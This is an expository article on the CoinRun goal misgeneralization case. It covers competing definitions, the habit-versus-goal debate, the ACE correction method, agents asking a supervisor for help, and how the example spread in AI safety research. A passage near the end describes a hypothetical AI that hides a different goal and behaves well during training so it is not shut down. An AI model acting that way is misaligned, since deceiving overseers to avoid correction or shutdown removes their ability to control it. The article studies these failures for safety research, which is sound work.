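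CoinRun levels are full of saws, enemies and chasms, so a device that always pressed right would explain a successful run poorly. A device that could detect saws and jump over them would explain it much better. The result therefore depends on what the devices can detect and how much weight the simple ones get. Langosco and colleagues acknowledge that useful weights for the goals are hard to choose and that the computation soon becomes intractable in complex environments. When they call the CoinRun policy goal-directed in their conference talk, they are relying on its visible behavior, not on this formula.

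Shah and colleagues define goal misgeneralization without using mixtures of agents and devices. They call a model's behavior consistent with a goal if the model already does that task well with no further training. Goal misgeneralization occurs when the model is capable of the intended task, but its behavior in the new setting is consistent with some other goal and not with the intended one.

Applied to CoinRun, the two definitions come out like this:

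| Requirement | Whose definition | CoinRun agents trained with a fixed coin |
|---|---|---|
| Low reward in the new setting | Langosco and colleagues | Met, although accidental coins raise the reward |
| Goal-seeking explains the trajectories better than fixed policies do | Langosco and colleagues | Not computed |
| Capable of the intended task | Shah and colleagues | Likely for coins near the usual route, less clear for coins that require turning back |
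| Behavior not consistent with the intended goal | Shah and colleagues | Met |
| Behavior consistent with another goal | Shah and colleagues | Met in levels where the agent reaches the end |

Shah and colleagues count CoinRun as an example of goal misgeneralization. To check whether the agent meets their capability requirement, someone could compare how long a coin-ignoring agent and an untrained one take to learn to fetch moved coins. A network whose later layers no longer represented the coin might need more retraining than one that only had to change its response to the coin.

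The last requirement would be easy to meet if any goal were allowed, since even a stone rolling downhill behaves consistently with the goal of reaching the bottom. For their own examples, Shah and colleagues therefore require a non-trivial task that the model performs almost as well as possible. Reaching the right-hand end is only partly non-trivial, since agents trained without any image often managed it too.

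*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) deals with this by treating success as stronger evidence of a goal when fewer policies would achieve it. In one experiment, an agent had to reach any square in a goal region. When the region grew from one square to four, the measured goal-directedness fell from 37.8 to 18.9, even though the best policy kept aiming for the same part of the region. By this reasoning, a CoinRun agent provides much stronger evidence of a goal when it gets past a dozen saws and enemies than when it crosses a level with few obstacles.

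### Habit or goal

A sceptic can describe the CoinRun agent without mentioning goals, as having a habit of pressing right and a set of learned responses to obstacles, such as jumping at a chasm. On this account, nothing in the network needs to represent a destination. The account fits the agent's behaviour when the wall was passable, when it kept going beyond any place it had reached in training. It also fits the behaviour of Armstrong and colleagues' agent, which jumped up and down at the end wall and did only slightly better than a right-moving script at collecting coins.

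*Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) describes an agent whose habit can be read directly from its policy. The policy is a decision tree, a chain of simple questions about the squares around the agent. The agent was trained in a grid with lava and a goal that never moved. The tree showed that it had learned only to avoid stepping into lava and to keep an empty space on its left, which made it follow the wall. It got stuck when the goal or the lava moved. After more varied training, it could solve such levels, and the tree was still readable.

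The work presents an agent getting stuck as goal misgeneralization, but under the CoinRun team's criterion, getting stuck is a capability failure. The CoinRun agents' behavior is harder to dismiss as a capability failure because they can still navigate the levels when the coin is moved.

Defenders of the word "goal" can reply that neither definition requires the network to represent a goal internally. Both Langosco et al. and Shah et al. say that goal misgeneralization can occur without mesa-optimization, in which the network itself learns to search for ways to achieve some objective. Langosco et al. add that their experiments don't demonstrate mesa-optimization.

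This reply works well for DeepMind's definition. If a habit reliably takes the agent to the right-hand end of new levels, its behavior is consistent with that goal, and the sceptic's description can be true as well. The reply works less well for the original definition, which explicitly contrasts goal-seeking with fixed policies. If a fairly simple habit explained the agent's trajectories better than any goal did, the CoinRun agent would not meet the definition that its experimenters proposed.

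Describing the agent as having a goal or a habit also leads to different predictions. An agent with the goal of reaching the right-hand end should find another way there when pressing right stops working, whereas one with only a habit would keep pressing right. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) likewise describes a goal-directed policy as one that should adapt to new circumstances and probably choose actions for their consequences. It scores a policy by how much more likely that policy is to be sampled by a goal-directed method than by a less goal-directed one, such as picking policies at random. As with the mixtures of agents and devices, the score depends on which distributions the researchers choose.

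*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) proposes a test of intention based on an agent's reasons for acting. Informally, an agent intends an outcome if it would no longer prefer its action once another action was guaranteed to bring about the same outcome. For example, if plants were certain to grow without watering, someone who waters them to make them grow would stop, while someone who waters them for pleasure would continue.

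By this standard, the ordinary CoinRun agent doesn't seem to run in order to get the coin, because it runs in much the same way when the coin is elsewhere or invisible. It doesn't seem to run in order to reach the wall either, because it keeps running after reaching it. The test is harder to apply to moving right for its own sake, because no other action could guarantee that outcome. Ward and colleagues also show that their behavioral test matches an agent's own reasons only under strong assumptions, including that the agent remains optimal when its environment changes, which the CoinRun agent clearly doesn't.

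A level with a dead end would separate habit from goal more clearly. The path to the right would lead into a closed pocket, and the only way to the end of the level would be back to the left and over the top. An agent with a habit of pressing right would stay in the pocket, while one with the goal of reaching the end would turn back. The original agents had no memory and little practice at turning back, so their results would be hard to interpret. A fairer test would use agents with memory, trained on winding levels with the coin always at the right-hand end. If these agents found their way through new kinds of winding level but still ignored a moved coin, a habit of pressing right could not explain the result.

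Researchers could also give an agent a choice and vary the price. Brown and Young did the first part in their mazes. Their object scores give the probability of choosing A over B as

1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

If A's score is one point above B's and B's is one point above C's, the agent should choose A over B 73% of the time and A over C 88% of the time. Such scores could not fit an agent that preferred A to B, B to C and C to A, so their good fit in the mazes suggests that the agent's choices are coherent. A test in CoinRun could use forks with a coin on one side and a tall end wall on the other, varying the distances and directions from level to level. If the agent made longer detours for one than for the other, whichever side it was on, this would be good evidence that it has a goal. If it always took the right-hand branch, "presses right" would be a better description.

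Researchers could also look for evidence inside the network. They could trace which parts of the actor produce the running, and use copies saved during training to see when those parts formed. They could then try to change only the agent's destination, as TurnTrout's group tried to do when directing the mouse to a corner. If a single edit made the character run left through a level and still jump over saws, the network would have to store its direction separately from its skills. Running right would look more like part of those skills if every such edit also ruined the jumping.

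## Correcting the agent after training

Varying the coin's position during training prevents the failure, as does choosing training levels by regret, the method in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*. But developers may discover the failure only after training an agent that runs past coins. In CoinRun, they could train a new agent with moved coins in about 30 hours. This is possible only because the game rewards the agent for reaching the coin wherever it lies. Outside a game, someone often has to measure the outcome before the agent can be rewarded, and nobody may be doing that in the new situation. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to correct a trained agent without giving it rewards on the changed levels.

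### Two guesses at the reward

The company Aligned AI calls its proprietary method ACE, short for Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation. Armstrong and colleagues first trained an agent on ordinary levels with the usual reward. They then put it in levels with the coin at a random place and withheld the reward there. The correction has four steps:

1. The agent explores 50 changed levels, mainly by moving right, and stores the first 50 time steps of each. That makes at most 2,500 records. Each record combines the last two images, which show how the character is moving, with a bar whose shade of grey encodes the agent's action.
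2. ACE compares these records with rewarded and unrewarded moments from ordinary levels. It produces two hypotheses about the reward, R₀ and R₁, which agree on the ordinary levels and disagree on some of the new images.
3. A person looks at one image that R₀ rates highly and one that R₁ rates highly, and picks the one that shows success.
4. The agent trains for 100,000 more steps on changed levels, using the chosen hypothesis in place of the game's reward.

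In CoinRun, R₀ turned out to correspond to reaching the right-hand end and R₁ to getting the coin. In simplified form, they rate the possible situations like this:

| What the image shows | R₀ | R₁ | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary level, character away from the end | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ordinary level, character at the coin by the wall | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Changed level, character at a coin on a ledge | 0 | 1 | ½ |
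| Changed level, character at the wall with no coin there | 1 | 0 | ½ |

The ordinary levels supply only the first two rows, so they can't distinguish between the hypotheses. The changed levels supply the other two without any reward. If a level takes about 100 steps, the agent seldom reaches the wall in the first 50, so the stored images probably show many more coins on ledges than bare walls.

Armstrong and colleagues say ACE uses diversification, but they don't explain how it finds its two hypotheses. Diversification methods train several models that fit the same labelled data in different ways, then select one. An earlier method, DivDis, gives one network several outputs. It trains them all to predict the labels correctly, and penalizes them if one output's prediction on unlabelled data can be inferred from another's. If the unlabelled data includes coins away from walls, one output can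 learn to track the wall and another the coin. Armstrong and colleagues knew of no earlier work that had applied diversification to reinforcement learning.

They also trained a "prudent" agent that skips the human's choice and maximizes the average of R₀ and R₁. They tested the corrected agents on 50,000 levels with moved coins, as they did the ordinary agent. The last column gives the share of the room above the right-moving script that each agent used:

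| Player | Coins collected | Share of room used |
|---|---|---|
| Right-moving script | 55.50% | 0% |
| Ordinary agent | 59.13% | 8% |
| ACE, average of both hypotheses | 65.42% | 22% |
| ACE, hypothesis chosen by a person | 71.70% | 36% |

The ACE agent that used the human's choice collected the coin 12.57 percentage points more often than the ordinary agent. The prudent agent achieved half of that gain without asking a human.

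The averaged reward may explain why the prudent agent did less well. For example, the coin might be 50 steps from the start and the wall 100, with the episode ending when the character touches the coin, as in the ordinary game. With a discount rate of 0.999, the agent would get an averaged reward of about 0.48 for going straight to the coin, 0.45 for going only to the wall, and 0.88 for going to the wall and then back to the coin. The best plan is therefore to pass the coin and return for it, which takes longer and gives the character more chances to die. An agent that hasn't learned to turn back gets almost as much reward by going only to the wall as by going straight to the coin.

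The ACE agent also behaved differently from the ordinary agent in the levels that Armstrong and colleagues describe. The ordinary agent jumped up and down at the right-hand wall with the coin behind it, while the ACE agent went back and got the coin. In a level where the ordinary agent stayed on the left, short of a group of monsters, the ACE agent jumped straight to the coin and ended the level before the monsters could reach it.

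Shah and colleagues count a failure as goal misgeneralization only if the agent is capable of the intended task, and these results are evidence that ordinary agents are. The extra training lasted 100,000 steps, or perhaps 1,000 attempts at a level, which is only 0.05% of the original 200 million steps. An agent that needs so little practice to start fetching coins must already have had most of the skills. However, Armstrong and colleagues don't report how an untrained network would do after the same 100,000 steps, or how often the corrected agent succeeded when it had to turn back.

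### How much ACE solved

Armstrong and colleagues write in *CoinRun: Solving Goal Misgeneralisation* that ACE can solve the CoinRun challenge, should solve many similar test problems, and could scale to a full solution.

The 71.70% is good evidence that ACE improved the agent, since the gain is far too large to come from luck in the choice of levels. It is weak evidence that ACE solved the problem, because the agent still missed 28.30% of the coins, and Armstrong and colleagues don't say how often it died and how often it ran past the coin to the wall. If it died in nearly all of those levels, it would have the right goal but poor skills. If it ran to the wall in more than half of them, the original failure would remain in over 14% of all levels. If even an excellent agent could collect only 90% of the coins, ACE would have achieved 47% of the possible improvement instead of 36%.

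Training another agent for the same 100,000 steps with the game's true reward would have shown how much of the shortfall comes from R₁ being inaccurate and how much from the short training. Several runs with different training seeds would have shown how reliably ACE finds a hypothesis about the coin.

An inaccurate R₁ could be especially harmful because the agent trains to maximize it. The network that Hilton and his colleagues examined once mistook a yellow-brown background shape for a coin. If R₁ made the same mistake, the agent could earn its substitute reward by standing next to such shapes. The reward itself would then be badly written, a problem the original CoinRun never had.

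The claim that ACE uses no new reward information also needs some qualification. The agent never receives the game's reward on changed levels, but the person who picks an image tells it which goal is correct. Armstrong and colleagues rightly count this as a single bit, a choice between two options. One bit is enough only because ACE has already narrowed the possible goals to two and one is right. With 16 equally likely hypotheses, a person would have to supply four bits.

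Picking an image also leaves open what the hypothesis behind it responds to. A picture of the character touching a coin fits "get the coin" and "touch something round and yellow" equally well. The 50 changed levels separate coins from walls, which allows ACE to tell those two apart, but they don't separate coins from other yellow objects. A later change in the game could expose that ambiguity.

ACE requires less of a designer than varying the coin's position during training, because the designer doesn't have to guess beforehand that the position will matter. However, the designer does need images from the new situation, and a person who can recognize success in them, before relying on the agent there. The later 100,000 steps also took place on changed levels, so the agent may have practised on many more levels than the original 50.

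In September 2023 the company presented the result to the press as a breakthrough. Kahn (2023), in *A one-year-old U.K. startup says it’s achieved a major breakthrough in AI*, added the condition "if it holds up in real-world testing". He reported that the company had a patent pending and had recently raised $730,000 at a valuation of $24 million. Armstrong, the company's chief technology officer, told Kahn that he had seen good progress with half as many examples, and that the company wanted the agent to find the right goal the first time it encountered unfamiliar data.

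In the paper, the ordinary agent's 59% is only the score of an agent that had received no remedy, though Kahn describes it as the previous best result under these conditions. He also writes that ACE tests which hypothesis best accounts for the new data, but in the CoinRun experiment a person chose the hypothesis, and Armstrong and colleagues leave automatic selection to later papers. The new images alone could not have determined the choice, because without rewards they fit both hypotheses equally well.

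No independent team appears to have replicated the result, and none could do so from the paper alone because it leaves out the algorithm. Two of the five authors, Armstrong and Rebecca Gorman, founded the company that owns ACE, and Gorman is its chief executive. The scores may be correct, but they were reported by people with a financial interest in them.

### Asking a supervisor

An agent could also keep its faulty goal but hand over control when something looks unfamiliar. Trinh and colleagues tested this with their supervisor, which was trained on levels with moved coins and stands in for a person who knows what to do there.

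Trinh and colleagues left the cost of a supervisor's time out of the reward because it varies too much between applications for one figure to suit them all. Instead, they recorded the percentage of steps on which the agent asked the supervisor for help, and compared methods whose agents asked equally often.

When the agent made requests based on its actor's uncertainty, a cut-off at the lowest 20% of confidence values from ordinary levels led to requests on very close to 20% of steps in the changed levels. Other cut-offs gave similarly close matches. A noticeable overall drop in confidence should have raised these percentages, so the actor seems to have been about as confident with the coins moved as it was in ordinary levels.

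Trinh and colleagues also used Deep SVDD, the program that scores how unusual its input is, on the raw game image as well as on the agent's penultimate layer. They show the average rewards only on graphs, but they describe the order clearly:

| How the agent decides when to ask | Result with moved coins |
|---|---|
| Never asks | Worst |
| Five measures of the actor's uncertainty | Better than never asking, with no significant difference between the five |
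| Deep SVDD on the game image | Barely better than the uncertainty measures |
| Deep SVDD on the penultimate layer | Clearly better than the uncertainty measures |
| Asks at random | Clearly better than the uncertainty measures, about equal to Deep SVDD |
| Programs trained on the changed levels to divide control | Far better than all the others |

Every method of asking for help improved on the agent acting alone, even when the agent asked very rarely. When the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley announced the work of Trinh and colleagues, it said that asking for help "mostly" mitigates goal misgeneralization, although the current methods have "substantial weaknesses".

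Comparison with the random method shows that little of the improvement came from choosing well when to ask. A supervisor that knows where to go will help whenever it gets control, so beating an agent that never asks is easy. An agent that recognizes unfamiliar situations should also beat one that asks at random, but none of the methods that could work without training on the changed levels clearly did.

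Timing probably accounts for this. With the uncertainty measures, the agent asked mostly at the right-hand wall, after it had passed the coin. Suppose that it gets there at step 200 and stays until step 1,000, asking on 20% of all steps. That gives the supervisor 200 moves, but if nearly all of them come at the wall, they are too late to stop the agent running past the coin. An agent that asks at random gives the supervisor about 40 of the first 200 moves. If five moves near a ledge decide whether the character touches the coin, the supervisor makes at least one of them with probability

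1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.67

Going back for the coin from the wall is also harder than stopping for it on the way. The agent requests help for only one step at a time, so it takes over again if its confidence returns as the supervisor leads the character away from the wall, and it may then run right. Trinh and colleagues suggest letting the supervisor keep control for longer. They would also like the agent to learn from the help, which it currently doesn't do.

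In a game, an agent that asks for help too late only loses points. Trinh and colleagues point out that waiting for a mistake before asking largely defeats the purpose, because in other settings the mistake may be damaging or dangerous.

Some of the same researchers followed this up on a larger scale. Danesh, Trinh and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Coordinate with Experts*, compared 23 methods in 19 environments, including CoinRun. This time they charged for help. On each step that the supervisor controls, the reward falls by

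α × (the supervisor's average reward per step)

where α is a price between 0 and 1. If the supervisor averages 8 points in 100 steps and α is 0.5, each request costs 0.04 points and 30 requests cost 1.2. At a price of 1, handing over the whole level leaves an average of about zero. The researchers score a method by its rewards across the whole range of prices.

No method came first in more than 3 of the 19 environments, and asking at random, at a well-chosen frequency, beat more elaborate methods in several. Measures of the agent's uncertainty did significantly better than Deep SVDD in 10 environments, although Deep SVDD had done better in the moved-coin experiment. How the methods rank therefore seems to depend heavily on the environment and on what has changed in it.

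The cut-off is also hard to set because the agent can't practise with the supervisor beforehand. Danesh and colleagues instead simulated this practice on the training levels, with the trained agent acting as the supervisor and a weaker version of it as the agent needing help. This worked well in most environments. CoinRun was one of two notable exceptions, where choosing the cut-off under the real test conditions would have markedly improved the results.

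The CoinRun agents in this study were trained on easy levels and tested on hard ones. That shift can make an agent fall into chasms, but the coin is still at the right-hand end of the level. The results therefore concern capability failures and don't show whether newer methods would detect that the coin had moved.

### Would a more capable agent notice the ambiguity?

One commenter on the ACE results argued that an AI able to do scientific research would correct itself. If it found a coin away from the wall, it would notice that its past rewards fit two goals equally well. It would give each goal roughly even odds, then try both or ask a person, and adjust the odds until it was reasonably sure which goal was right.

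In CoinRun the experiment would be short. Suppose the coin and the right-hand end of the level are equally likely to be the goal, and touching a coin in the middle of a level has a 99% chance of being rewarded if the coin is the goal and a 1% chance if the right-hand end is. One rewarded touch would then move the odds to 99:1 in favor of the coin.

The commenter concluded that an AI that can reason like this is unlikely to have serious trouble with misgeneralized goals, and that one that can't is too poor at science to improve itself much, which limits the danger. He allowed for exceptions, such as an AI with superhuman powers of persuasion or control over weapons.

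The argument depends on the AI wanting to know which goal is correct. A related forum post, *Requirements for a STEM-capable AGI Value Learner (my Case for Less Doom)*, makes that assumption explicit by considering only value learners, systems that try to learn what people prefer while acting on their current understanding of those preferences. An agent that already pursues the right-hand end of the level for its own sake could use scientific ability to work out that its designers wanted the coin and still have no reason to fetch it.

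The CoinRun agents could not run the commenter's experiment of trying both goals. The original agents never see their reward, have no memory, and stop learning when training ends. DeepMind's agents could carry information from one step to the next, but their training did not reward them for testing a goal. In ACE's changed levels, trying both goals would not have helped, because neither the coin nor the wall gave any reward. Of the commenter's two tests, only asking a person could work there, and ACE had to prepare the question.

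## How the case became a standard example

AI safety researchers had been discussing this kind of failure for years before anyone trained an agent that showed it. Much of the discussion followed *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, in which Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) considered mesa-optimizers, trained systems that search for ways to achieve some objective. Training favors systems that score well, whatever their objectives, so a mesa-optimizer that pursues a proxy could do well throughout training and then keep pursuing the proxy where it no longer coincides with the reward. Researchers use the term "inner alignment" for the match between a system's own objective and its training objective.

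According to *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Paul Christiano had drawn a similar distinction in 2018 between "benign" failures, in which an agent stops behaving capably, and "malign" ones, in which it capably pursues something unintended. Langosco and colleagues mention another term from that year, "reward-result gap", for the difference between a model's training objective and what it appears to be optimizing.

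### From proposals to a demonstration

*Concrete experiments in inner alignment*, a list of proposed tests, suggested looking for situations in which a model learns a proxy, pursues it competently in new environments, but does badly on the true reward. The purpose was both to learn which proxies models tend to pick up and to produce a clear demonstration that could help convince people the problem was real.

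Matthew Barnett proposed the keys-and-chests game, in which only opening chests earns a reward. An agent trained where keys are scarce might learn to value keys for their own sake, and a maze full of keys would then reveal the mistake. Barnett wanted this maze to be much larger than the training mazes, so that nobody could blame a poor score on a lack of skill.

Evan Hubinger proposed training an agent to reach the exit of a maze, which would be marked with a green arrow. After training, the experimenter would move the arrow and see whether the agent went to the exit or to the arrow. Langosco and colleagues credit Hubinger with the idea behind their cheese maze, but they reversed the roles of place and object, making the cheese the intended goal and the corner the proxy.

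In 2021 jbkjr and Langosco wrote that nobody had yet demonstrated such a failure empirically. They hoped their examples would convince machine-learning researchers outside the safety community, especially those who study distribution shift. They modeled their examples on CoastRunners, a boat-racing game in which OpenAI trained an agent on a score that rewarded hitting targets along the course. The agent circled through the same targets repeatedly and earned a high score without finishing the race.

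Whether Langosco and colleagues gave the first demonstration depends on what counts as a goal. Shah and colleagues point to earlier image classifiers that fit the same description. One program for judging skin lesions was more likely to call a lesion malignant if there was a ruler in the picture. Another, for chest X-rays, was more likely to predict pneumonia in images from hospitals with sicker patients. But it is hard to say whether the skin lesion program was bad at its intended task or good at a different one, recognizing rulers. Langosco and colleagues argue that skills and goals are easier to separate in reinforcement learning, because skills roughly correspond to understanding how the environment works and goals to the reward. They later made a narrower claim that is easier to defend, that they provided the first explicit examples in deep reinforcement learning.

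### A new name

The team first called the failure "objective robustness failure", a term it took from Hubinger. Rohin Shah then proposed "goal misgeneralization", and both the DeepMind paper and the final version of the team's paper use that name. Langosco and colleagues say they switched to avoid having two names for one phenomenon and to prevent confusion with reward misspecification. The old name could cause that confusion because "objective" is also a common word for the reward.

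Langosco and colleagues explain that they wanted the new name to stress the connection with generalization without relying on any notion of optimization. A researcher can therefore accept that the CoinRun agent misgeneralized without taking a position on whether its network performs any optimization.

### Who took it up

The forum post drew little attention at first, with five comments, one of them a moderator's note. LessWrong lists ten later posts that mention it, including a yearly review of alignment research and a set of slides on the field. In one of the comments, Shah posted a summary he planned to run in the Alignment Newsletter, a digest of alignment research. He was glad that someone had finally run such experiments, and he especially liked CoinRun because it was so clear that the agents' skills had carried over but their objective had not.

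In 2022 Shah and colleagues replicated the experiment and put videos of their agents on a public website. Their paper includes CoinRun in an appendix of examples from earlier literature, while its main examples are new. They use the whole collection to support an argument about much more powerful systems. The argument compares two hypothetical AI systems, both very knowledgeable. One does its task as its designers intended. The other has a different goal but knows that people may shut it down if it behaves badly, so it acts exactly like the first during training and gets the same reward, even if the reward is correct.

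CoinRun illustrates only part of that argument. Its reward was also consistent with two different goals, but the agent hid nothing and had no notion of being in training. A milder example of theirs is closer to CoinRun. An assistant trained before the COVID-19 pandemic to arrange Alice's social life might have learned to book restaurants, because she always met her friends there. During the pandemic, it might then keep urging her to meet at restaurants after she had asked for a video call.

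By 2023 Armstrong and colleagues called CoinRun "one of the key standard challenges" in goal misgeneralization. They had an interest in saying so, because they were presenting their company's algorithm as a solution to it. Still, they chose CoinRun to establish their reputation, and Trinh and colleagues chose it in 2024 to test whether an agent would ask for help.

More recent researchers often cite the case but run their experiments on something else. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) and Brown and Young (2026) both cite the two 2022 papers to explain what goal misgeneralization is, then run their own tests in mazes. Brown and Young want to predict how a sequence of training stages shapes what an agent pursues. They note that developers also train today's leading AI systems in several stages, some of which are meant to shape the systems' values.

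Their study needed 298 agents. Training that many on the original CoinRun settings, at 30 hours each, would have taken one graphics processor about a year, which may be one reason to prefer small mazes. Danesh and colleagues did use CoinRun in 2025, but they left the coin in its usual place and made the levels harder.

This shows that CoinRun is a familiar reference among researchers who work on goal misgeneralization. It is weaker evidence that the example convinced the outsiders the team had in mind, because several people who spread it were close to the project. Shah had advised the team before he named the phenomenon and led the replication. David Krueger co-wrote both the 2022 CoinRun paper and the 2025 paper on regret.

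### Why this example and not the others

The team published several demonstrations together, and comparing them suggests why CoinRun stood out, although nobody has studied the question.

The CoinRun agent was clearly supposed to collect the coin, but the intended goal is less clear in the maze with colored shapes. An agent trained to reach a yellow diagonal line chose a yellow gem over a red line in 89% of 102 trials, excluding those in which the red line blocked its way to the gem. Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralization only if the designer wanted the agent to seek lines, since choosing the gem would be correct if the goal was to reach yellow objects.

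The failure in CoinRun is also easy to see. A viewer watches the character jump a chasm, dodge an enemy and run straight past the coin, which is the only source of reward. The failure in the keys-and-chests game is harder to spot, because the agent collects keys it can't use but also goes on opening chests. Langosco and colleagues point out that the detour for extra keys doesn't lower the episode's total reward and is worse only because later rewards count for less. A viewer has to know how many chests are left to see that anything is wrong.

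Neel Nanda, another commenter on the forum post, said a major strength of the CoastRunners clip was that it was funny and easy to share. He found the team's folder of videos hard to navigate and suggested showing five to ten seconds of the agent in training, followed by five to ten seconds of it in the test.

CoinRun also had practical advantages. The training game already existed, so nobody could suspect the team of designing it to mislead the agent, and a small group had the resources to repeat the training. Researchers could also reduce the failure by moving the coin in some of the training levels, which let them test an explanation for it as well as show it on video.

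### Common misstatements

Shah and colleagues distinguish between what the designers want, the reward they write down, and what the system ends up doing. These distinctions help to separate CoinRun from CoastRunners, since comparing the two can make CoinRun look like a case of specification gaming, also known as reward hacking.

| | CoastRunners | CoinRun |
|---|---|---|
| What the designers wanted | Finish the race | Get the coin |
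| What earned reward | Hitting targets | Getting the coin |
| What the agent did | Circled round the same targets | Ran to the right-hand end |
| Reward it earned | High | None, unless it hit the coin by accident |
| Where the mismatch lies | Between the wish and the reward | Between the reward and the behavior |

The remedies also differ. The designers of the boat race could have rewarded finishing, but CoinRun's reward was already correct.

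Some people also cite the experiment as evidence of mesa-optimization. For instance, a commenter on the forum post *trying to make a treacherous mesa optimizer* linked to the team's paper as earlier work "demonstrating mesa-optimization". Langosco and colleagues say their work neither demonstrates nor addresses mesa-optimization.

Mesa-optimization also does not always bring goal misgeneralization, since a model that runs a search could pursue exactly the right objective by means nobody wants. Langosco and colleagues give the example of a system that is meant to make predictions but acts to make them come true. They add that the two failures might be the same under a broad enough definition of mesa-optimization, so the disagreement is partly about words. The mistake is still easy to understand, because the experiment grew out of a discussion about mesa-optimizers, and Shah suggested an article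 on mesa-optimization as background reading in his summary for the newsletter.

Armstrong and colleagues' ordinary agent ignored the coin but still got it in 59% of levels, mostly by accident. A reader who takes "ignores the coin" to mean "misses the coin" could easily expect a score close to zero.

A last mistake is to think that the agent was heading for the wall. The team's later test with a passable wall showed that the value function favored the wall itself but the policy did not. Shah's summary suggests otherwise, because it described both as paying far more attention to the right-hand wall than to the coin. That was a fair reading in 2021, when jbkjr and Langosco had themselves written that both seemed to favor the end of the level.

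### Objections to its use as an example

One complaint is that the experimenters caused the failure deliberately. They knew that the coin never moved in training, so they moved it for the test, and the result is weak evidence of how often such failures happen when nobody is trying to cause one. Shah and colleagues concede that many of their own examples were designed to show goal misgeneralization and so provide little information about how likely it is in practice.

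They do offer a case they describe as found "in the wild". Other researchers at DeepMind had trained an agent to visit colored spheres in the correct order, often alongside an expert bot that knew the order. The agent learned to follow the bot. When the bot visited the spheres in a wrong order, the agent still followed it, kept collecting penalties and did far worse than an agent moving at random. The agent hadn't been trained as an example of goal misgeneralization, but someone had to design a bot that went the wrong way, so even this shift didn't arise by itself.

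They are unsure about their other case from outside the laboratory. InstructGPT, a language model that OpenAI trained on human preferences to be helpful, truthful and harmless, gave detailed advice on stealing from a grocery store. It may have learned to give informative answers to any question because most of the questions it saw in training were innocent. However, OpenAI had told the people rating its answers to put helpfulness first, so they might have rewarded that answer, in which case the model was behaving as it had been trained to.

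The objection therefore still holds for how often the failure occurs. To answer it, Shah and colleagues would like someone to vary features that stay fixed in training, one at a time, and count how many produce the failure.

Another doubt is that a larger system might not make such a crude mistake. The CoinRun agents have small networks and play a simple game, and jbkjr and Langosco called their own environments toy examples. Shah and colleagues' counterexamples include Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters. They gave it ten worked examples of evaluating expressions such as *x* + *y* − 3, each with exactly two unknown values that the model had to ask for. It then handled expressions with one or three unknowns well. But when there were none, as in 6 + 2, it asked "What's 6?" before answering, even though its instructions had told it to give the value once it knew all the variables.

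That is a harmless slip, in a model several years old, and it doesn't show that larger models fail as often as small ones. It does show that size alone is no protection. A further example has no neural network at all. An assistant learns to book flights for Alice from her past choices, giving each flight the score

*a* × cost + *b* × stops + *c* × night

where "night" is 1 for a night flight and 0 otherwise. Alice dislikes all three, and her true values for *a*, *b* and *c* are −1, −5 and −3. In one example, she takes a non-stop night flight costing 7 over a night flight costing 4 and a day flight costing 8, each with one stop. Her values give the three flights scores of −10, −12 and −13, so her choice comes out on top. But the values 1, −5 and 2, which belong to someone who likes expensive night flights, give scores of 9, 1 and 3, and her choice comes out on top again. The same happens in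 her other example. An assistant that settles on the second set has learned from its data without error, yet in Shah and colleagues' test case it books her the worst flight on offer.

The most natural objection is that nobody told the agent what the goal was. If every training level fits both "get the coin" and "go right", it seems unfair to call either of them a mistake. Langosco and colleagues agree that the reward in CoinRun is underspecified, and say that the failure is then unavoidable if the agent's inductive biases don't match what the designer intended. They use "misgeneralization" to mean a mismatch with the designer's intention, so the agent need not have overlooked anything.

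In other cases, the agent had more evidence of the intended goal. In DeepMind's game with apples and shields, the agents earned reward for apples in training and never for shields, yet those trained on short episodes still collected too many shields. The agent that followed the misleading bot could see its own recent reward, including penalties, at every step of the test. Shah and colleagues remark that it could in principle have inferred from this that it was visiting the wrong places. Training did little to teach it to make that inference, because the bot had always gone to the right places then.

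A designer could also describe the task to the agent in ordinary language. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* mentions 2023 work by Starace, who investigated whether such descriptions steer agents towards the intended goal. The original CoinRun agents received only images and rewards.
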